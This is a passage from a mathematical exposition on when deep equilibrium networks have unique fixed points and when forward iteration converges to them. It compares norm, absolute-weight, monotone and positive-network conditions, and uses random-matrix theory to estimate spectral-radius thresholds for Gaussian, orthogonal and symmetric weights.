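where D_t is a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1. Unlike the linearised equation near a fixed point, this one is exact, but D_t changes from step to step in ways that depend on the input and on both states. Convergence for every input follows if all products of the form D_t W ⋯ D_1 W D_0 W shrink to zero. The largest average growth factor per step over all such products is the joint spectral radius of the matrices DW, and it should be below 1. In the two-unit example, the choice D = diag(1, 0) at every step already gives a growth factor of 2.

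The joint spectral radius is hard to compute for large matrices, so the practical conditions replace it with something larger and easier.

The simplest replacement for the spectral radius is the operator norm, ‖W‖. Multiplying by D_t never lengthens a vector, so each step multiplies the distance between the two states by at most ‖W‖. If ‖W‖ < 1, the layer is a contraction, and by Banach's theorem it has a unique fixed point to which the iteration converges from every starting point. The error shrinks at every step, so there is no transient growth, and we can use ‖W‖ to bound in advance the number of steps needed to reduce the error by a given factor for any input.

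The condition excludes many matrices for which the iteration would converge, since a matrix that strongly stretches even one direction violates it. Contraction also weakens the influence of distant information. In an implicit graph network, each iteration carries a signal one edge further and shrinks it by the contraction factor γ, so after ten edges a factor of 0.9 leaves 35% of the signal and a factor of 0.5 leaves 0.1%. *MGNNI* (2022) proves this exponential decay and concludes that earlier implicit graph networks have a limited range, even though they iterate to equilibrium.

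Measuring each unit on its own scale relaxes the norm condition and keeps the guarantee. Let S be a diagonal matrix of positive scales. Diagonal matrices commute, so S(D_t W)S^(-1) = D_t(SWS^(-1)), and the iteration converges for every input if some S makes the operator norm of SWS^(-1) less than 1. Yildiz and colleagues recommend this condition in the equivalent form that WᵀPW − P is negative definite for some positive diagonal P (with P = S²). If W is symmetric, triangular or free of negative entries, such an S exists whenever ρ(W) < 1, so for these matrices the rule of thumb does guarantee convergence for every input.

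The triangular matrix [[0.9, 5], [0, 0.9]], whose powers grow before they decay, passes this test because rescaling one coordinate brings its norm below 1. A tanh layer with these weights therefore converges for every input. The eigenvector norm in the saturating example gives no such guarantee because it mixes the two units, while clipping acts on each unit separately.

### Ignoring the signs of the weights

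El Ghaoui and colleagues bound each coordinate separately. Let |W| be the matrix of absolute values of the entries of W. No slope exceeds 1, so |δ_{t+1}| ≤ |W||δ_t| in every coordinate, and after t steps |δ_t| ≤ |W|^t |δ_0|. If ρ(|W|) < 1, the right-hand side goes to zero. Applying the bound to successive iterates shows that they converge, so a fixed point exists. The bound also implies that any two fixed points are equal. Forward iteration therefore converges to the unique solution from any start.

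The saturating example clearly fails this test. Its W has a spectral radius of 0.5 only because negative entries cancel positive ones, while |W| = [[2, 3.75], [1, 2]] has a spectral radius of 3.94. Because |W| has no negative entries, the condition does not depend on cancellation that a saturated unit could later undo.

The condition ρ(|W|) < 1 ignores the signs of the weights, so it also ignores cancellation that would help. El Ghaoui and colleagues point out that a triangular W is well-posed for ReLU exactly when its diagonal entries are below 1, however negative they are, while ρ(|W|) exceeds 1 as soon as one diagonal entry falls below −1. Excluding some of these well-posed networks is justified if the solver is forward iteration, which fails on the ReLU unit with weight −2.

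*Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* (2021) recovers the excluded cases with a condition that keeps the sign of each unit's weight on itself and takes absolute values only of the other weights. This condition guarantees a unique solution, but it does not guarantee that plain forward iteration reaches that solution, since the unit with weight −2 satisfies it.

ρ(|W|) is hard to control during training because the set of matrices with ρ(|W|) < 1 is not convex. A more convenient condition is that the absolute weights in each row sum to less than 1. This guarantees ρ(|W|) < 1, since the largest row sum is never smaller than ρ(|W|), and the matrices that satisfy it form a convex set. Any ReLU network with ρ(|W|) < 1 can be rescaled to meet this condition. Multiplying a unit's output by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the network's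 function unchanged, and suitable constants bring the largest row sum as close to ρ(|W|) as desired, but this rescaling does not work for tanh.

Gu and colleagues extend the condition to graphs. Their network solves X = φ(WXA + B), where each column of X is the state of one node and A is the adjacency matrix, which records which nodes are connected. If X is written as one long vector, the entries of its weight matrix are the products of each entry of A with each entry of W, and the condition becomes ρ(A)·ρ(|W|) < 1. If every node has four neighbours and A is not normalised, ρ(A) is 4 and the absolute weights in each row of W may sum to no more than about 0.25. If the graph is directed and has no cycles, ρ(A) is zero and the network converges for any W, for the same reason that a feedforward network always converges.

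After each gradient step, Gu and colleagues replace W with the nearest matrix that satisfies the row-sum limit. *Transforming PageRank into an Infinite-Depth Graph Neural Network* (2022) argues that this projection moves the update away from the direction of steepest descent, and that the strict limit complicates the theory and the code. *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) also argues that the limit adds complexity.

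Restricting the weights to guarantee convergence can be more worthwhile in control engineering. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) uses ρ(|W|) < 1 to ensure that each sensor measurement yields exactly one hidden state. Otherwise, the controller's action would not be well defined.

### Monotone networks

The norm and absolute-value conditions both limit weights that could not possibly create a second fixed point. A unit with weight −100 pushes back against any change in its own state, so it can have only one equilibrium. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, build their condition on this observation. They require

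I − (W + Wᵀ)/2 ⪰ mI for some m > 0

which means that no eigenvalue of the symmetric part of W, (W + Wᵀ)/2, exceeds 1 − m. There is no lower limit on these eigenvalues, and the antisymmetric part of W, which describes rotation, can be of any size.

To prove uniqueness, suppose that z and z′ both solve the equation, and let Δ = z − z′. The arguments of φ then differ by WΔ and its outputs differ by Δ. In each coordinate, the slope of φ is between 0 and 1, so the change in output times the change in argument is at least the square of the change in output. Summing over the coordinates gives ΔᵀWΔ ≥ ‖Δ‖². But ΔᵀWΔ depends only on the symmetric part of W and is at most (1 − m)‖Δ‖², so Δ = 0. Existence follows from Brouwer's theorem for tanh and hard-tanh, and from monotone operator theory in the general case.

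Every W with an operator norm below 1 satisfies Winston and Kolter's monotone condition, as do many other matrices. However, the condition does not guarantee that forward iteration converges. For example, the map z → tanh(−2z) meets the condition with m = 3, but forward iteration fails on it. A damped iteration converges if its step size is below 2m/L², where L is the operator norm of I − W. Peaceman–Rachford splitting, a method from convex optimisation, converges for any step size and usually in fewer iterations, but it requires inverting a matrix built from W.

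Many layers satisfy the monotone condition at initialisation, but Winston and Kolter note that training normally moves W out of the permitted region. They avoid projections by writing the weights as

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

with A and B free. The symmetric part of this W is (1 − m)I − AᵀA, which can never exceed (1 − m)I, and every permitted W has this form. An optimiser can therefore change A and B as it likes. For convolutional layers, both the formula and the matrix inverse need special treatment.

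The margin m also measures how much error in the weights the guarantee tolerates. If W changes by a matrix with operator norm below m, the largest eigenvalue of its symmetric part moves by less than m and stays below 1. This matters for networks whose weights are rounded to a few bits, which *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) studies.

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, give each unit its own positive weight in the uniqueness proof. With these weights on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, the requirement becomes

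2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ ≻ 0 for some positive diagonal Λ

and Λ = I recovers the condition of Winston and Kolter. The argument still works because the inequality between output and argument holds in each coordinate separately, so any positive weighting of the coordinates preserves it.

For W = [[0, w], [0, 0.5]], Winston and Kolter's condition requires |w| < 1.41, while the relaxed condition allows any w with a suitable Λ. No limit on w is needed because the second unit does not depend on the first, so the two cannot form a loop. The relaxed condition also includes every matrix with ρ(|W|) < 1 and every matrix that passes the rescaled norm test. Revay and colleagues also provide a free parameterisation of this condition, and a stricter version that limits how much a change in the input can change the output. Like the monotone condition, the relaxed condition guarantees a unique solution but not the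 convergence of forward iteration.

### Positive networks and the nonlinear spectral radius

Other results restrict the signs of the weights but not their size. *Positive Concave Deep Equilibrium Models* (Gabor, Piotrowski and Cavalcante, 2024) uses non-negative weights, positive inputs and an activation, such as tanh, that is concave for non-negative arguments. For non-negative states, increasing the state then never decreases any output of the layer f, and multiplying the state by a factor λ > 1 multiplies every output by less than λ.

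Together these properties rule out a second positive fixed point. If z and z′ are both positive fixed points, let λ be the smallest number for which z ≤ λz′ in every coordinate. If λ were greater than 1, then z = f(z) ≤ f(λz′) < λf(z′) = λz′ in every coordinate, so a smaller number would also work, contradicting the choice of λ. Therefore z ≤ z′. Swapping z and z′ in the argument gives z′ ≤ z, so z = z′.

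Whether a fixed point exists depends on how the layer behaves far from the origin. Gabor and colleagues consider the limit of f(pz)/p as p grows, a simpler map that keeps only the growth of f at large states. Its nonlinear spectral radius is the largest factor λ by which it multiplies some non-zero, non-negative state. If this radius is below 1, a fixed point exists. For tanh and other bounded activations, the limit is zero, so the nonlinear spectral radius is zero for any non-negative W. For ReLU, the limit is Wz, and the condition reduces to the ordinary ρ(W) < 1. Piotrowski, Cavalcante and Gabor (2021), in *Fixed points of nonnegative neural networks*, show that such existence conditions are weaker than earlier ones based on operator norms.

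For example, the iterates of z = tanh(5z + 0.1) from zero are 0.10, 0.54, 0.992 and 0.9999, so convergence is fast despite the weight of 5. The result does not rule out negative solutions. This equation has two, near −0.025 and −0.9999, but no iteration that starts at a non-negative state can reach them.

The Jacobian J at the positive fixed point z* always has a spectral radius ρ below 1. By concavity, Jz* ≤ f(z*) − f(0), which is less than z* in every coordinate, and a non-negative matrix that shrinks every coordinate of some positive vector has ρ < 1. In experiments on three image datasets, Gabor and colleagues found that forward iteration needed only a few steps and that this number did not grow during training. A drawback of these conditions is that they prevent any unit from inhibiting another.

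Sittoni and Tudisco (2024), in *Subhomogeneous Deep Equilibrium Models*, try to remove the sign restriction. They keep the states positive by adding a constant to tanh, and they measure the distance between two states with the Thompson metric, which is the largest ratio between corresponding coordinates on a logarithmic scale. Their central requirement is |F′(z)z| ≤ μF(z) in each coordinate, where F is the layer and F′ its Jacobian. This means that increasing every coordinate of the state by 1% may change each output by at most about μ%. For tanh plus a constant above 1.2, the requirement holds with μ < 1 for any W. They conclude that forward iteration is a contraction with a unique positive fixed point, without any restriction on the weights.

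As stated, the theorem is false for weights of mixed sign. For example, F(z) = tanh(Wz) + 1.25 with W = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] meets the requirement but has three positive fixed points: (1.25, 1.25), (2.21, 0.29) and (0.29, 2.21). When the iteration starts from (1.26, 1.24), the difference between the coordinates roughly doubles at each step at first, and the iteration ends at (2.21, 0.29). The requirement covers only what happens when all coordinates grow together, and here they move in opposite directions.

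The same paper defines a stronger property, |F′(z)||z| ≤ μF(z), with the absolute value taken entry by entry. This property does imply a contraction, because in logarithmic coordinates the absolute values of the entries in each row of the Jacobian sum to at most μ. When the weights are non-negative, the two properties are equivalent and W can be any size, but when the weights have mixed signs, the stronger property again limits their size.

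*Fixed Points Without Fixed Diffusion* relies on the weaker property for a graph network whose messages can change sign, so the paper's proof that the equilibrium is unique has the same gap. Its experiments are still informative. Residuals kept falling and test accuracy held through 100 iterations.

Deidda, Guglielmi and Tudisco (2025), in *Nonlinear Joint Spectral Radius*, study layers that change from step to step. Their maps act on non-negative states, and multiplying the state by λ ≥ 1 multiplies the output by at most λ. For a bounded family of such maps, every sequence of maps from the family drives the state to zero at a uniform geometric rate exactly when the family's nonlinear joint spectral radius is below 1.

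### The limits for the network of width 1,000

The running example has Gaussian weights of mixed sign, so the results for positive networks do not apply to it. Each of the other conditions sets an upper limit on the weight scale √V.

Ling, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Global Convergence of Over-parameterized Deep Equilibrium Models*, cite a standard bound on the operator norm. The norm of such a matrix is at most 2√V, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the width grows. This bound is below 1 when √V is below 0.5. They start training with √V just below 0.5 and prove that, for a wide enough ReLU network with a squared-error loss, gradient descent reaches a global optimum while the norm stays below 1 throughout training.

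The average absolute value of a Gaussian weight with variance V/N is √(2/π)·√(V/N), or 0.0252√V at N = 1,000, so each row of |W| sums to about 25.2√V. Because the row sums are nearly equal, the vector of ones is nearly an eigenvector of |W|, and ρ(|W|) is also about 25.2√V. The condition ρ(|W|) < 1 therefore requires √V to be below about 0.04. The row-sum condition requires the largest of the 1,000 sums, about 27√V, to be below 1, which lowers the limit to 0.037. Both limits shrink as 1/√N, so at N = 10,000 the condition on ρ(|W|) would require √V to be below about 0.013.

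For the monotone condition, averaging W with its transpose halves the variance of the off-diagonal entries. The largest eigenvalue of the resulting symmetric matrix is about √2·√V. The condition requires this eigenvalue to be below 1, so √V must be below about 0.71.

| Condition | Approximate value | Largest √V | Solver with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ(\|W\|) < 1 | 25.2√V | 0.04 | forward iteration |
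| Operator norm of W < 1 | 2√V | 0.5 | forward iteration |
| Largest eigenvalue of symmetric part < 1 | 1.41√V | 0.71 | damped or splitting |

When √V is close to 0.71, the monotone guarantee is of little use with the damped solver. At √V = 0.7, the margin m is 0.01 and L is about 2.1, so the guarantee covers only step sizes below 0.005.

Yildiz and colleagues and Revay and colleagues give different units different weights, but this barely raises the limits for a large Gaussian matrix. Such a matrix stretches many directions almost as much as the one it stretches most, and together these directions involve all units about equally, so there is no small group of units to reweight. These relaxations help when the connections have structure, as in a triangular matrix.

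All three limits are below the scale at which forward iteration is predicted to fail on the running example, which is well above 1. Part of the difference arises because the limits must hold for every input, including b = 0. With that input, the zero state is a fixed point where φ has slope 1 at every unit, so the Jacobian is W itself. A large Gaussian W has a spectral radius of about √V, so the zero state is unstable when √V > 1, and no condition could then guarantee that forward iteration converges to the same fixed point from every start for every input. The unit-variance input in the running example avoids this by pushing many units to where φ is flat.

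## The spectral radius of a random weight matrix

The eigenvalues of a large random matrix, unlike those of a small one, fill a predictable region whose edge depends almost entirely on the weight scale √V and the kind of matrix. Agarwala and Schoenholz compare three kinds, and √V has the same meaning in each. The Gaussian family has independent Gaussian entries of variance V/N, as in the running example. An orthogonal matrix is √V times a uniformly random rotation or reflection. The symmetric family, which physicists call the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble (GOE), has W_ij = W_ji, with Gaussian entries of variance V/N off the diagonal and 2V/N on it.

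| Family | Eigenvalues for large N | ρ(W) | Operator norm | Linear network fails at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | evenly over a disc of radius √V | √V | 2√V | V = 1 |
| Orthogonal | on the circle of radius √V | √V | √V | V = 1 |
| Symmetric | on the real line from −2√V to 2√V | 2√V | 2√V | V = 1/4 |

The last column follows from the condition ρ(W) < 1 for the linear network z = Wz + x. The corresponding limits on the weight scale √V are 1, 1 and 0.5.

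The first row is the circular law, which holds for independent entries of any distribution with mean zero and variance V/N. The law describes only the proportion of eigenvalues in each region, so it allows a few to lie outside the disc, where even one is enough to stop forward iteration from converging. Mathematicians therefore had to prove separately that the spectral radius tends to √V. Han (2026), in *Large deviations of the spectral radius of iid subgaussian random matrices*, traces the first such bounds to 1986 and notes that a proof from 2022 needs only a finite variance.

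An orthogonal matrix preserves length, so each of its eigenvalues has absolute value 1. Multiplying the matrix by √V moves them all to the circle of radius √V.

The eigenvalues of a symmetric random matrix follow the semicircle law, with density near λ proportional to √(4V − λ²). The radius is twice that of a Gaussian matrix because of feedback between pairs of units. A signal that goes from unit i to unit j and back is multiplied by W_ij W_ji. In a symmetric matrix this product is a square, and the N squares for one unit add up to about V. In a Gaussian matrix the products have random signs and nearly cancel. If x has unit variance, the average squared coordinate of W^t x is V^t in a wide Gaussian or orthogonal network, but in a symmetric one it is V, 2V², 5V³, 14V⁴ and 42V⁵ for t = 1 to 5. The coefficients are the Catalan numbers, whose successive ratios approach 4, so the length of W^t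 x eventually grows by a factor of 2√V per step.

In a wide tanh network with tied Gaussian weights and no input, the zero state becomes unstable when √V passes 1. Clark (2026) notes in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* that the activity becomes chaotic at the same point.

### Tied and untied weights

With untied weights, each step uses a new random matrix that is independent of the current state. If m_t is the average squared coordinate of z_t and x has unit variance, then m_{t+1} = 1 + Vm_t, which converges to 1/(1 − V) for any V below 1. This holds for every family of matrices, even symmetric ones.

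Tying the weights lets the network apply the same matrix to a vector that this matrix has already shaped. The fixed point is then z* = x + Wx + W²x + …, and its squared length contains the overlap of every term with every other. For wide Gaussian and orthogonal networks the overlaps of different powers average out, leaving 1 + V + V² + … = 1/(1 − V), as with untied weights. For symmetric matrices W^j x and W^k x overlap whenever j + k is even. Averaging 1/(1 − λ)² over the semicircle adds up all these overlaps and gives

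E[(z*_i)²] = (1/√(1 − 4V) − 1)/(2V)

At V = 0.16 the second moment is 2.08, compared with 1.19 for the other two families. Agarwala and Schoenholz give a different formula for the symmetric case because they drop a factor of 2 when differentiating a series. Their formula gives 0.42 at V = 0.16, which becomes negative when they subtract 1 to obtain a variance. Their conclusion about the threshold still holds. Near V = 1/4 the symmetric second moment grows as the distance from the threshold to the power −1/2, whereas near V = 1 the Gaussian and orthogonal second moments grow as the distance to the power −1.

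They attribute the difference to symmetric matrices being normal, but orthogonal matrices are also normal, and their second moment agrees with the Gaussian one. The difference arises because the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix are real, so their even powers cannot cancel. The eigenvalues of an orthogonal matrix spread evenly around a circle, which makes the average of λ^k zero for every k ≥ 1.

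The second moment also affects training. At infinite width, the neural tangent kernel determines what gradient descent learns, and for the linear DEQ this kernel depends on the average squared length of z*. Networks with symmetric and Gaussian weights of the same scale therefore learn different functions, however wide they are.

### How much the output length varies

Two inputs of equal length can produce outputs of very different lengths if the network amplifies some directions more than others. Agarwala and Schoenholz call their measure of this the length variance. Their formulas give a variance of 2q/N for z*·z*/N over random Gaussian inputs, where q is the average fourth power of the singular values of (I − W)^(-1). Without recurrent weights (W = 0), q is 1.

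Let V_c be the critical value of V, and let δ = 1 − V/V_c be the relative distance from it. The table gives the large-width limit of q and the power of δ with which q grows near V_c. For untied weights, V_c is 1 in every row.

| Family | q, tied | Power of δ, tied | q, untied | Power of δ, untied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | (1 − V)^(-4) | −4 | (1 + 2V − 2V²)/((1 − V)³(1 + V)) | −3 |
| Orthogonal | (1 + V)/(1 − V)³ | −3 | (1 + 3V)/((1 − V)²(1 + V)) | −2 |
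| Symmetric | (1 − 4V)^(-5/2) | −2.5 | similar to Gaussian | −3 |

The tied formulas agree with those of Agarwala and Schoenholz but are simpler. Their Gaussian result is a sum of three fractions. Over the common denominator (1 − V)⁴, the numerator is V² + 2V(1 − V) + (1 − V)² = (V + (1 − V))² = 1, so the sum is 1/(1 − V)⁴. Their symmetric result, after correcting the signs of two exponents in the main text, is a difference of two terms that reduces to (1 − 4V)^(-5/2), which is also the average of 1/(1 − λ)⁴ over the semicircle. For the orthogonal family, q is the average of 1/|1 − λ|⁴ around the circle. Expanding in powers of λ gives 1 + 4V + 9V² + 16V³ + …, which sums to the expression in the table.

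The Gaussian power of −4 comes largely from non-normality. A normal matrix with the same eigenvalues, spread evenly over the disc, would have a q equal to the average of 1/|1 − λ|⁴, which is (1 − V)^(-2). The Gaussian value is the square of that, (1 − V)^(-4). So although Gaussian and orthogonal matrices share a threshold, the eigenvalues alone are not enough to predict how unevenly a Gaussian network responds to its inputs.

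For untied weights, Agarwala and Schoenholz give a power of −2 for all three families. This is right only for orthogonal matrices. To see why, let M_t be the matrix that takes x to z_t, so that M_{t+1} = I + WM_t with a fresh W. Write a_t for the average squared singular value of M_t and b_t for the average fourth power. For Gaussian weights, multiplying out and averaging gives

a_{t+1} = 1 + Va_t

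b_{t+1} = 1 + 4Va_t + V²(a_t² + b_t)

The limits are a = 1/(1 − V) and the value of q in the table. The term V²a_t² is absent for orthogonal weights because an orthogonal matrix stretches all directions equally. Symmetric weights introduce an additional 2V, which does not change the power.

The published calculation is wrong because it treats products that share a matrix as independent. The first two terms of the untied sum after x are Wx and WW′x, where W is the latest matrix and W′ the one before it. Both contain W, so their joint contribution includes the average fourth power of W's singular values, which is 2V² for a Gaussian matrix, rather than the square of their average squared value, which is V². At V = 0.9, the published formula for q gives 217 and the corrected one gives 621.

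With tied Gaussian weights at the same V, q is 10,000, so tying still makes the output length much more variable. For Gaussian and orthogonal matrices, tying makes the power of the divergence more negative by one. For symmetric matrices, the power is less negative with tied weights, −2.5 instead of −3, but the divergence occurs at a quarter of the V at which it occurs with untied weights.

Since the average squared length also grows near the threshold, the relative variation is easier to interpret. At N = 1,000, these formulas give the following standard deviations of the squared length, as a percentage of its mean:

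| Distance δ | Gaussian | Orthogonal | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weights) | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 8.9% | 7.7% | 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 19% | 17% |

Agarwala and Schoenholz checked their tied formulas by drawing one matrix of width 5,000 from each family and computing q while varying V. For the orthogonal matrix, q followed the theory closely. For the symmetric matrix, q was smaller and departed from the prediction only at small δ. For the Gaussian matrix, q fluctuated most and did not rise steadily as V approached 1, because an eigenvalue came close to 1 before V did, making I − W nearly singular and (I − W)^(-1) very large.

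The formulas describe a typical wide matrix, not the average over all matrices of a given width. At any finite width, a Gaussian or symmetric matrix has a small chance of having an eigenvalue extremely close to 1, and these rare draws make the exact average of q infinite. This problem does not arise for orthogonal matrices when V < 1, because their eigenvalues are all at least 1 − √V away from 1.

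### Taking the width to infinity first

Much of the theory of wide networks takes the width N to infinity at a fixed number of steps t, and only then increases t. For the linear Gaussian network started at zero, the residual after t steps is the length of W^t x. At fixed t, its square divided by N tends to V^t as N grows. If V < 1, V^t goes to zero as t increases, so every such network converges in this order of limits.

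A real network has a fixed width N and can iterate indefinitely. If its weight matrix has an eigenvalue of absolute value 1.01, the corresponding part of the error grows by 1% per step, which amounts to only about 10% after 10 steps but a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000. An analysis that takes N to infinity before the number of steps leaves out this growth, because the stray eigenvalue disappears in the first limit.

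Bar, Seleznova and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Glorot Initialization for Long-Range Linear Recurrences*, work out how long this takes. Glorot initialisation, a standard scheme for feedforward networks, gives a square Gaussian matrix V = 1. For complex Gaussian entries and an input of unit variance, they show that the average squared coordinate of W^k x is at least

(1/(k + 1)) · (1 + 1/N)(1 + 2/N) ⋯ (1 + k/N) ≈ e^(k²/2N)/(k + 1)

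For a fixed k, the exponential tends to 1 as N grows, so the bound does not indicate instability. But once k is a few times √N, the exponential dominates. At N = 1,000, the bound is 1.3 after 100 steps and about 780,000 after 200. These values are averages over matrices, and most of each average comes from the draws with the largest spectral radius, so a typical network explodes more slowly. In simulations with real matrices of width 500, the norm of W^k x also grew rapidly.

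In contrast, Gao and Liu (2023), in *Wide Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, report that for DEQs, unlike ordinary infinitely deep networks, the limits of width and depth can be exchanged. Agarwala and Schoenholz prove a related result for the linear Gaussian DEQ: at any fixed V < 1, each coordinate of z* tends to a Gaussian distribution as N grows, with the variance that the width-first calculation predicts. The two orders agree in the limit because, with V fixed below 1, the chance of a spectral radius above 1 vanishes as the network widens. They give different results for a network of given width whose V is close to 1.

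### Chance deviations at finite width

How close the spectral radius can safely be to the stability threshold depends on how far the largest eigenvalue deviates from its limiting value. Agarwala and Schoenholz say that their formulas for Gaussian and symmetric matrices hold when N is much larger than δ^(-2/3), because the fluctuations of the largest eigenvalue, which they say follow the Tracy–Widom distribution, are then small enough. Both the condition on N and the claim about the distribution need correcting.

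The Tracy–Widom distribution describes the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric Gaussian matrix, as *Spectral Radii of Large Non-Hermitian Random Matrices* (2014) notes. A non-symmetric matrix behaves differently. Rider and Sinclair (2012), in *Extremal laws for the real Ginibre ensemble*, prove that for real Gaussian entries and large N

ρ(W) ≈ √V · (1 + √(γ/4N) + G/√(4γN)), with γ = ln(N/(2π(ln N)²))

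Here G is a random number with the Gumbel distribution function exp(−½e^(−t)). Gumbel distributions typically arise for the maximum of many nearly independent quantities. In 2003, Rider found the corresponding result for complex entries, with e^(−t) in place of ½e^(−t). *Universality of extremal eigenvalues of large random matrices* (Cipolloni, Erdős and Xu, 2023) extends the complex result to independent entries that need not be Gaussian and leaves the real case to later work.

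Cipolloni and colleagues also explain why the maximum behaves this way. On the order of √N eigenvalues lie just outside the disc, spread around its edge, and those far apart are almost independent. The spectral radius is the largest of their absolute values, so it is usually above √V, and it approaches √V as N grows.

At N = 1,000, γ is 1.20 and the formula gives a distribution centred 1.7% above √V. But Rider and Sinclair warn that the approximation improves slowly with width, and their γ is positive only when N exceeds about 165. For numerical work they recommend solving γ²e^γ = N/2π instead, which gives γ = 2.92 and a shift of 2.7%. An upward shift of about 2% is a fair estimate, with random variation of about 1% from one matrix to another. A linear Gaussian network of this width therefore typically stops converging when √V is about 0.98 rather than 1. The shift also slows iteration below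 the threshold. At √V = 0.95, each decimal digit of accuracy takes about 73 steps if ρ is 2% above √V, compared with 45 if ρ equals √V.

Bar and colleagues use this formula to shrink the weights slightly at initialisation. At N = 1,000, their correction reduces √V from 1 to about 0.967, which should keep ρ below 1 in about 86% of draws. They compare this with 61% for uncorrected real matrices, but 61% is the limiting chance that ρ stays below the shifted centre, so it is only an upper bound on the chance that ρ stays below 1. Without the correction, the chance that ρ stays below 1 goes to zero as N grows. This chance is easy to calculate for complex Gaussian entries, because the absolute values of the eigenvalues behave as independent random numbers, and at N = 1,000 it is less than one in a million. Their comparison therefore understates the need for the correction.

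Larger deviations are rare. For real Gaussian entries, Han's theorem gives the chance that ρ(W) exceeds r√V, for a fixed r > 1, as roughly

exp(−(N/2)(r² − 1 − 2 ln r))

ignoring factors that vary more slowly than exponentially with N. With √V = 0.9, forward iteration fails if r is above 1.11, and at N = 1,000 the exponential is about seven in a million. The same rate applies to some discrete distributions, such as weights that are +√(V/N) or −√(V/N) with equal probability. Deviations in the other direction are rarer still. The chance that ρ(W) falls below a fixed fraction of √V is at most e^(−cN²) for some positive constant c, because a single stray eigenvalue can raise the spectral radius, while lowering it requires every eigenvalue to move inward. So a wide Gaussian linear network with √V = 1.1 will almost certainly fail.

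Symmetric matrices stay closer to their limit. Their eigenvalues thin out towards the ends of the semicircle, and the number within a small relative distance ε of an end is proportional to Nε^(3/2). This number falls to about one when ε is of order N^(-2/3), which sets the scale of the fluctuations. The largest eigenvalue is about √V(2 + TN^(-2/3)), where T follows the Tracy–Widom distribution, with mean −1.21 and standard deviation 1.27. At N = 1,000 it is on average 0.6% below 2√V, with a standard deviation of 0.6%. The spectral radius also depends on the smallest eigenvalue, but the chance that either of the two lies beyond its limit is only about 30%.

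For symmetric matrices, the fluctuations are small compared with δ when N^(-2/3) is much less than δ, which means N must be much larger than δ^(-3/2). Agarwala and Schoenholz inverted the exponent, giving δ^(-2/3). For Gaussian matrices, the fluctuations scale as about N^(-1/2), so N must be much larger than δ^(-2), with an additional logarithmic factor. At δ = 0.01, the published condition requires a width well above 22, while the corrected conditions require widths well above 1,000 for symmetric matrices and 10,000 for Gaussian ones. With the logarithmic factor, a Gaussian matrix needs a width of more than 50,000 before its spectral radius is typically below 1 at this value of δ.

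The spectral radius and operator norm of a scaled orthogonal matrix both equal √V exactly at every width, so a linear network with such weights and V < 1 always converges, and its error shrinks at every step.

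## Deriving the threshold for tanh and hard-tanh

A linear network of width 1,000 with Gaussian weights stops converging when √V is close to 1. Tanh and hard-tanh raise this limit because their units saturate. The increase depends on how many units saturate, which depends on the weights.

Agarwala and Schoenholz deal with this circularity in three steps. They first find the variance q of the pre-activations, the coordinates of h* that enter the activation function. They then use q to compute the spectral radius r of the Jacobian. Finally, they find the critical weight scale, which is the value of √V at which r reaches 1. For the running example, this value is about 1.72 with hard-tanh and 2.54 with tanh.

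### The variance of the pre-activations

The fixed-point equation h* = W(φ(h*) + x) makes each pre-activation a sum of 1,000 terms, W_ij(φ(h*_j) + x_j). Suppose the weights behave as if someone had drawn them without regard to h*. The sum is then approximately Gaussian with mean zero, and its variance is V times the average square of φ(h*_j) + x_j. Multiplying out the square gives

q = V(E[φ(h)²] + 2x̄E[φ(h)] + σ_x²)

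where h is a Gaussian number with mean zero and variance q, x̄ is the average coordinate of the input, and σ_x² is the average squared coordinate. The middle term vanishes because the input has mean zero. With tanh or hard-tanh it would vanish anyway, since both are odd functions and E[φ(h)] is zero. What remains is the self-consistent variance equation:

q = V(E[φ(h)²] + σ_x²)

The unknown q appears on both sides, but repeated substitution finds it quickly. For hard-tanh with V = 1 and σ_x = 1, starting from q = 1 gives the sequence 1, 1.52, 1.59, 1.60, where it stays. These are also the predicted variances of h_1, h_2, h_3 and h_4 when forward iteration starts from zero. The solution is unique because E[φ(h)²] is a concave function of q for both activations, and a concave curve that starts above zero crosses the line y = q only once.

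The same equation appears in the theory of ordinary deep networks, where every layer has its own weights. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, track the variance from layer to layer and add a constant bias variance at each step. In the DEQ, Vσ_x² replaces that bias variance. Gao, Liu and colleagues show that tied and untied weights give the same Gaussian distribution in the infinite-width limit for a DEQ stopped after a fixed number of iterations.

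Tying the weights can change the variance. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) examines a residual network, h_t = Wφ(h_{t−1}) + h_{t−1}, in which the state grows much faster with tied weights than with untied ones, because the old state already contains earlier products with W and the new product tends to point in the same direction. The DEQ replaces its state at every step, so these contributions do not accumulate.

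### From the variance to the spectral radius

The Jacobian is J = W diag(φ′(h*)), and the second step is the formula

r² = V·E[φ′(h)²]

for Gaussian and orthogonal weights. So the spectral radius is the weight scale multiplied by the root-mean-square slope.

Hard-tanh with Gaussian weights is the easiest case. E[φ′(h)²] is then the fraction p of unsaturated units, and stability depends only on the block of W that connects these units to one another. This block is a Gaussian matrix with pN rows and entries of variance V/N = Vp/(pN), so by the circular law its spectral radius is √(Vp).

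With tanh, the slopes take all values between 0 and 1. Suppose the coordinates of an error δ are independent of the slopes. After one step, coordinate i of the error is the sum of W_ij φ′(h*_j)δ_j over j. The average square of this sum is V·E[φ′(h)²] times the average square of δ, so one step multiplies the squared length of the error by r² = V·E[φ′(h)²]. *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* (2024) derives the same radius from the theory of matrices whose columns have different variances, since multiplying column j by a slope multiplies its variance by the slope squared.

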